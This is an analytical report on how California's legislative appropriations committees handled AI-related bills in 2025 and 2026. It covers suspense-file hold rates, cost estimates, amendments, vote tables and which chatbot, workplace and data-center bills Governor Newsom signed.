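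The committee adopted author amendments that changed the definition of a companion chatbot. Under the new definition, a chatbot had to keep up a persona that offered companionship or claimed to provide mental health therapy, give humanlike responses, be likely to stir the user's emotions, and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A homework helper without such a persona would not be covered. Covering fewer products might reduce lawsuits and therefore court costs, but the amendments mainly affected which companies had to comply.

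AB 1018 would have set rules for automated systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as housing, jobs, credit and health care. According to StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report*, the committee's staff expected the bill to cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That is at least a hundred times the Justice Department's yearly estimate for SB 53.

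Most of that money would have gone to public agencies' own compliance rather than to a regulator. Public agencies make many of the decisions the bill covered, so, like private companies, they would have had to pay for audits, staff training, notices and appeals. The University of California's health system alone expected to pay over $40 million at the start and $24 million a year after that. The State Controller's Office expected to spend more than $1 million a year on new staff.

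Some of these estimates relied on a very broad reading of the bill. The State Water Resources Control Board predicted costs in the millions because the text "could encompass many current tools used, like excel workbooks". The board's costs would be much lower if the bill did not apply to ordinary spreadsheets. Agencies that have to comply with a bill also have a reason to estimate high, since they would have to cover any shortfall in the money the Legislature gave them.

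Counting a bill's cost to the state favors narrow bills. The state pays for a few attorneys when a law covers a handful of AI companies, but it must also comply itself when a law covers everyone who uses automated decisions. Counting these costs can also help a bill's private opponents. The Business Software Alliance, the Software and Information Industry Association and the state Chamber of Commerce argued that AB 1018 was too broad. The Water Board's estimate amounted to much the same objection, and the committee was bound to take it seriously.

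The committee passed AB 1018, but the bill stalled on the Senate floor in September. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October.

### Whether technology companies stop bills here

Critics of the suspense file suspect that technology companies use it to kill AI bills quietly. The Transparency Coalition's *Held in suspense*, written before the May hearing, made a mild version of this claim. It told supporters that some "behind-the-scenes discussions and dealmaking may occur" but gave no example of a company doing this.

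The industry lobbies at this stage. Its trade groups wrote to Senate Appropriations about SB 1047 in 2024, and they opposed SB 53 and AB 1018 while those bills were before the fiscal committees. The Privacy Committee said that opposition shaped SB 53, but the changes were made in the Assembly, and they weakened the bill without stopping it.

The evidence that companies got Senate Appropriations to hold a bill is much weaker. The committee let AB 1018 through despite powerful opponents and an enormous estimated cost, which would have given it an easy excuse to hold the bill. Industry opposition is therefore not always enough to stop a bill, though this case is little evidence about less prominent bills such as SB 468.

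Caballero said that the committee weighs costs and leaves policy to others. In April 2025 she said it would look at the whole budget alongside the bills before deciding which could move forward. On August 18 she said more bluntly, "This Committee does not look at policy issues," according to another CalMatters transcript. Eleven days later the committee adopted the new definition of a companion chatbot in AB 1064. In her defense, this was the author's own amendment, as were the changes to SB 53 in May. But, as with SB 1047 in the Assembly, even a voluntary amendment may be a condition of getting a bill out of committee.

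Assembly Appropriations made a more obvious bargain on the same day. Its *Preliminary Results* (2025) show that it amended SB 371, on insurance for ride-hailing companies, to set a coverage limit of $60,000 per person and made the bill depend on AB 1340, by Wicks, taking effect. A private company's insurance requirements have little to do with the state's budget. The public can at least see these changes, even without knowing who asked for them.

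The official record gives little evidence of why a bill was held. SB 468 is listed as "Held in Committee and under submission", and the entry would be the same whether the reason was a software company's complaint, the bill's cost or its author's loss of interest.

Comparing many bills could help show whether the committee holds bills that the industry opposes more often than others that cost about the same. Thirteen bills are too few for this, and the effects of cost and industry opposition are hard to separate because broad rules tend to be both expensive for the state and unpopular with companies. Lobbying letters show what a company wanted, but they would not settle the matter either, because a senator might have held the bill without reading them.

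## AI bills under a new chair in 2026

In 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee passed nine of the 11 Senate AI bills on its suspense file in May and nine of the 11 Assembly AI bills in August. Two bills that the committee passed without an opposing vote later died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. At least three bills that it passed 5–2 became law.

### Bills left over from 2025

Anna Caballero still chaired the committee in January 2026, when it voted on bills carried over from 2025. An AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Senate Appropriations Committee advances dozens of measures in suspense-file votes* (2026), describes unanimous votes on some bills and 5–2 votes on others.

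SB 813, an AI bill that the committee held in May 2025, had reached the Assembly by August 2026. It concerned "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" when it was held, but by then it was listed as a bill on AI standards. Senate bills from 2025 had to pass the Senate by January 31, 2026, so SB 813 must have come off the suspense file by that deadline. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 300, on companion chatbots, faced the same deadline and also reached the Assembly.

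The committee passed SB 420, Padilla's bill on automated decision systems, in May 2025. In August 2026 Assembly Appropriations passed a Padilla bill with the same number, but it covered the welfare exemption, a property tax break for charities, instead of automated decision systems. Legislators can replace a bill's entire contents, so tracking a bill by its number can make a dead proposal look like a successful one.

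### The May hearing

On May 14 the committee acted on 11 AI bills under its new chair, Sabrina Cervantes. The table lists bills whose official subject is AI, chatbots, automated decisions, computer-made performers or jobs lost to technology. It also includes SB 1142, which appears in the official results only under its title, the Digital Dignity Act. The Senate results come from the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the Assembly results come from the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026).

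| Bill | Subject | Senate Appropriations, May 14 | Assembly Appropriations, August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 867 | Companion chatbots in toys | Passed as amended 7–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 903 | AI in mental health care | Passed 7–0 | Passed |
| SB 947 | Automated decisions about workers | Passed as amended 5–2 | Passed |
| SB 951 | Notice of job losses from technology | Passed as amended 5–2 | Passed as amended |
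| SB 1000 | AI transparency | Passed 5–0 | Not on the list |
| SB 1011 | AI in utilities | Passed as amended 5–2 | Not on the list |
| SB 1050 | Synthetic performers in advertising | Passed 7–0 | Passed as amended |
| SB 1119 | Companion chatbots and children | Passed 6–0 | Passed |
| SB 1142 | Digital Dignity Act | Held | Never reached it |
| SB 1146 | Digital replicas in health advertising | Passed 6–0 | Held |
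| SB 1248 | Automated decisions by state agencies | Held | Never reached it |

The committee held 18 percent of these bills, compared with 27 percent of all Senate measures on the file and 38 percent of the AI bills it considered in May 2025. The decline from 2025 does not show that the new chair made a difference, because holding one more AI bill would have raised the share to 27 percent, the same as for the whole file.

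Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, had no AI bill on the May file. Most of the AI bills on it covered particular uses, such as toys, therapy and hiring, rather than the safety of the most advanced models.

### Unanimous and divided votes

Three of the AI bills passed 5–2, with both Republicans opposed. SB 947 and SB 951 would put new duties on employers, and SB 1011 would regulate utilities. The bills on children's chatbots, mental health care and advertising would also regulate private businesses, but no member voted against them, so the Republicans were not opposing AI regulation in general.

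SB 903 passed 7–0, and SB 1000 passed 5–0 with two members not voting.

The committee's vote margins had little to do with whether the bills became law. SB 947 and SB 951 passed the committee 5–2 and became law. SB 1146 passed 6–0 but died in the Assembly's fiscal committee. SB 833, on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, also died there after the Senate committee passed it 6–0 in 2025.

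### Why SB 1011 passed and SB 1248 did not

The California Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 on May 4 to place SB 1011 and SB 1248, both concerning automated systems, on the suspense file, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results May 4, 2026* (2026). Ten days later, it passed SB 1011 with amendments and held SB 1248.

One possible reason is who would have had to pay. SB 1248 was about state agencies' own systems, so the state would presumably have paid most of the cost of complying. Much of the cost of SB 1011 would have fallen on utilities rather than the state budget.

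That explanation is incomplete, because the committee has passed other AI bills that put costs on public agencies. In 2025 it passed AB 1018 despite a very large estimated cost to them. In August 2026 it voted 7–0 for AB 2656, which concerns notice to public employees when AI performs work within the scope of their jobs. The committee gave no reason for holding SB 1248.

SB 1011 may not have gone much further. Neither it nor SB 1000 was among the bills that Assembly Appropriations took off its suspense file in August. A Senate bill can be absent from that list because it failed on the Senate floor, stalled in an Assembly policy committee, or cost too little to go on the file.

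### Senate bills in Assembly Appropriations

Assembly Appropriations decided on 13 AI measures on August 13 and held four, or 31 percent, compared with about 27 percent of all the measures on its file that day. The four were SB 833; SB 1146; SB 1106, on AI agents; and SCR 82, a resolution on an AI workgroup. The committee passed SB 300 by 13–0, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026), and also passed SB 1111, on digital replicas.

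SB 813 also passed, but with an amendment that sent it back to the Rules Committee with less than three weeks left in the session. The amendment also removed "contingency language", but the committee did not explain in its list what the bill had been contingent on.

That day the committee passed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947 unchanged, sent his SB 813 to the Rules Committee and held his SB 833. An author's standing with the committee may help a bill, but it can't explain why three bills by the same senator had different results.

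The other amendments to AI bills were small, and none of them was an obvious budget cut:

- SB 867: a clearer definition of "toy"
- SB 951: more detail on how the notice requirement applied to contractors and larger employers
- SB 1050: removal of a reference to another bill

When the committee amends a bill to save money, it says so. On the same day, it amended an electricity bill "to reduce CPUC workload", meaning work for the state's utilities regulator, and cut a research bond to $5 billion. It described none of its changes to AI bills as cost savings, though some might still have lowered costs, since a clearer definition can prevent lawsuits.

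The committee's list also includes, with the decision to pass SB 1119, the chair's request to become a joint author of the bill with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The chair asked to join five other bills as a principal co-author. These requests are among the few public signs that a chair likes a bill for its policy.

A bill that must pass two fiscal committees has much worse odds than either committee's hold rate suggests. For example, if each committee held 27 percent of bills and their decisions were independent, only about 53 percent of bills would survive both. Of the 11 AI bills in the table, six (55 percent) are recorded as clearing both suspense files. The decisions are not really independent, because a bill's cost and opponents carry over from one house to the other.

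### Assembly bills in Senate Appropriations

The Senate Appropriations Committee put most of the main Assembly AI bills on its own suspense file on August 3. The agenda had 424 measures, and only one author wanted to present a suspense bill, according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters. The committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* (2026) lists its decisions ten days later.

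| Bill | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AB 412 | Copyrighted material in AI training data | Held |
| AB 1405 | Enrollment of AI auditors | Passed 5–2 |
| AB 1609 | Customer service chatbots | Passed as amended 5–2 |
| AB 1883 | Workplace surveillance tools | Passed as amended 5–2 |
| AB 1979 | AI in health care | Passed 5–2 |
| AB 2023 | Companion chatbots and children | Passed 6–1 |
| AB 2392 | Generative AI in public colleges | Passed 7–0 |
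| AB 2504 | AI pilot program in community colleges | Passed 7–0 |
| AB 2545 | Report on AI's effect on the labor force | Held |
| AB 2575 | AI in health care | Passed as amended 5–2 |
| AB 2656 | Notice to public employees about AI | Passed 7–0 |

The table includes AB 1883 because Governor Newsom later signed it as part of a package of AI laws.

In August the committee again held two of 11 AI bills, while it held about 27 percent of all bills on the file. Across May and August it held four of 22 AI bills. At a 27 percent rate it would have held about six, and a difference of two bills could easily be due to chance.

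The three 7–0 votes were all on bills about public colleges or public employers. The bills that passed 5–2 mostly concerned private businesses, such as employers and companies that use chatbots for customer service. AB 2023 passed almost unanimously, as the Senate's bills on children and chatbots had in May. Assembly Appropriations passed SB 1119, which had the same official subject as AB 2023, on the same day, so each house's fiscal committee approved the other house's bill on the issue.

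Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 dealt with AI auditors. It addressed the small size of the AI auditing industry, a problem left unresolved when SB 53's audit requirement was abandoned.

Proposals for the state to study AI did badly. The Senate committee held AB 2545, and Assembly Appropriations held SCR 82. In 2025, the Senate committee had also held SB 579, which proposed a working group on AI and mental health. These were probably among the cheaper AI proposals, so cost alone is a weak explanation. Legislators looking for savings may find it easier to give up a report than a new protection, especially if nobody has organized to defend the report.

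The Senate committee's treatment of two bills on AI and jobs also suggests that the fiscal test can favor putting work on private companies. The committee held AB 2545, which called for a report on the subject, and passed SB 951, which required notice from employers.

### Data centers

The tables leave out bills about data centers, which run AI models, because most of those bills concerned electricity, water or environmental review. In May, Senate Appropriations passed SB 886, SB 887 and SB 1168 by 5–2 and held SB 978, on labor and electricity rates. Assembly Appropriations passed SB 886 and SB 887 in August without changes.

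The Senate committee passed all four of the Assembly's data center bills on August 13. AB 1577 (reporting), AB 2383 (electricity) and AB 2619 (water resources) each passed 5–2, and AB 2469 (disclosure of water use) passed 4–2. The committee held only one of the eight data center bills it considered in 2026, but every bill it passed had opponents.

### What became law

The August hearings were the last chance for bills to leave the fiscal committees before the session ended on August 31, according to the *Legislative Update* of the California State Association of Counties (CSAC). The AI measures held in 2026 (SB 833, SB 1106, SB 1142, SB 1146, SB 1248, SCR 82, AB 412 and AB 2545) are therefore dead. Legislators would have to introduce new bills to revive them.

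Newsom signed SB 947, SB 951 and AB 1883, along with a fourth workplace bill, AB 1331, which was not on the August 13 list. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the laws stop employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire workers, require them to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, and bar them from using surveillance tools in bathrooms.

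Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, praised the four laws. She had previously chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee and had defended the suspense process. Organized labor, like technology companies, is a powerful group with an interest in these bills. It wanted them passed, and all three that went through the 2026 suspense hearings survived.

The package also required public colleges to train students, faculty and staff on AI, which closely matches the subject of AB 2392. Its rules protecting doctors' judgment when they use AI address issues similar to those in AB 1979 and AB 2575.

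Earlier in September, Newsom signed laws to protect children from social media and AI chatbots, the Associated Press reported in *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (Sophie Austin, 2026). Four bills on companion chatbots had cleared the August suspense hearings: SB 300, SB 867, SB 1119 and AB 2023. The overlap in subject does not show which of the four he signed. Newsom's final year also produced new laws on data centers, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?* (2026).
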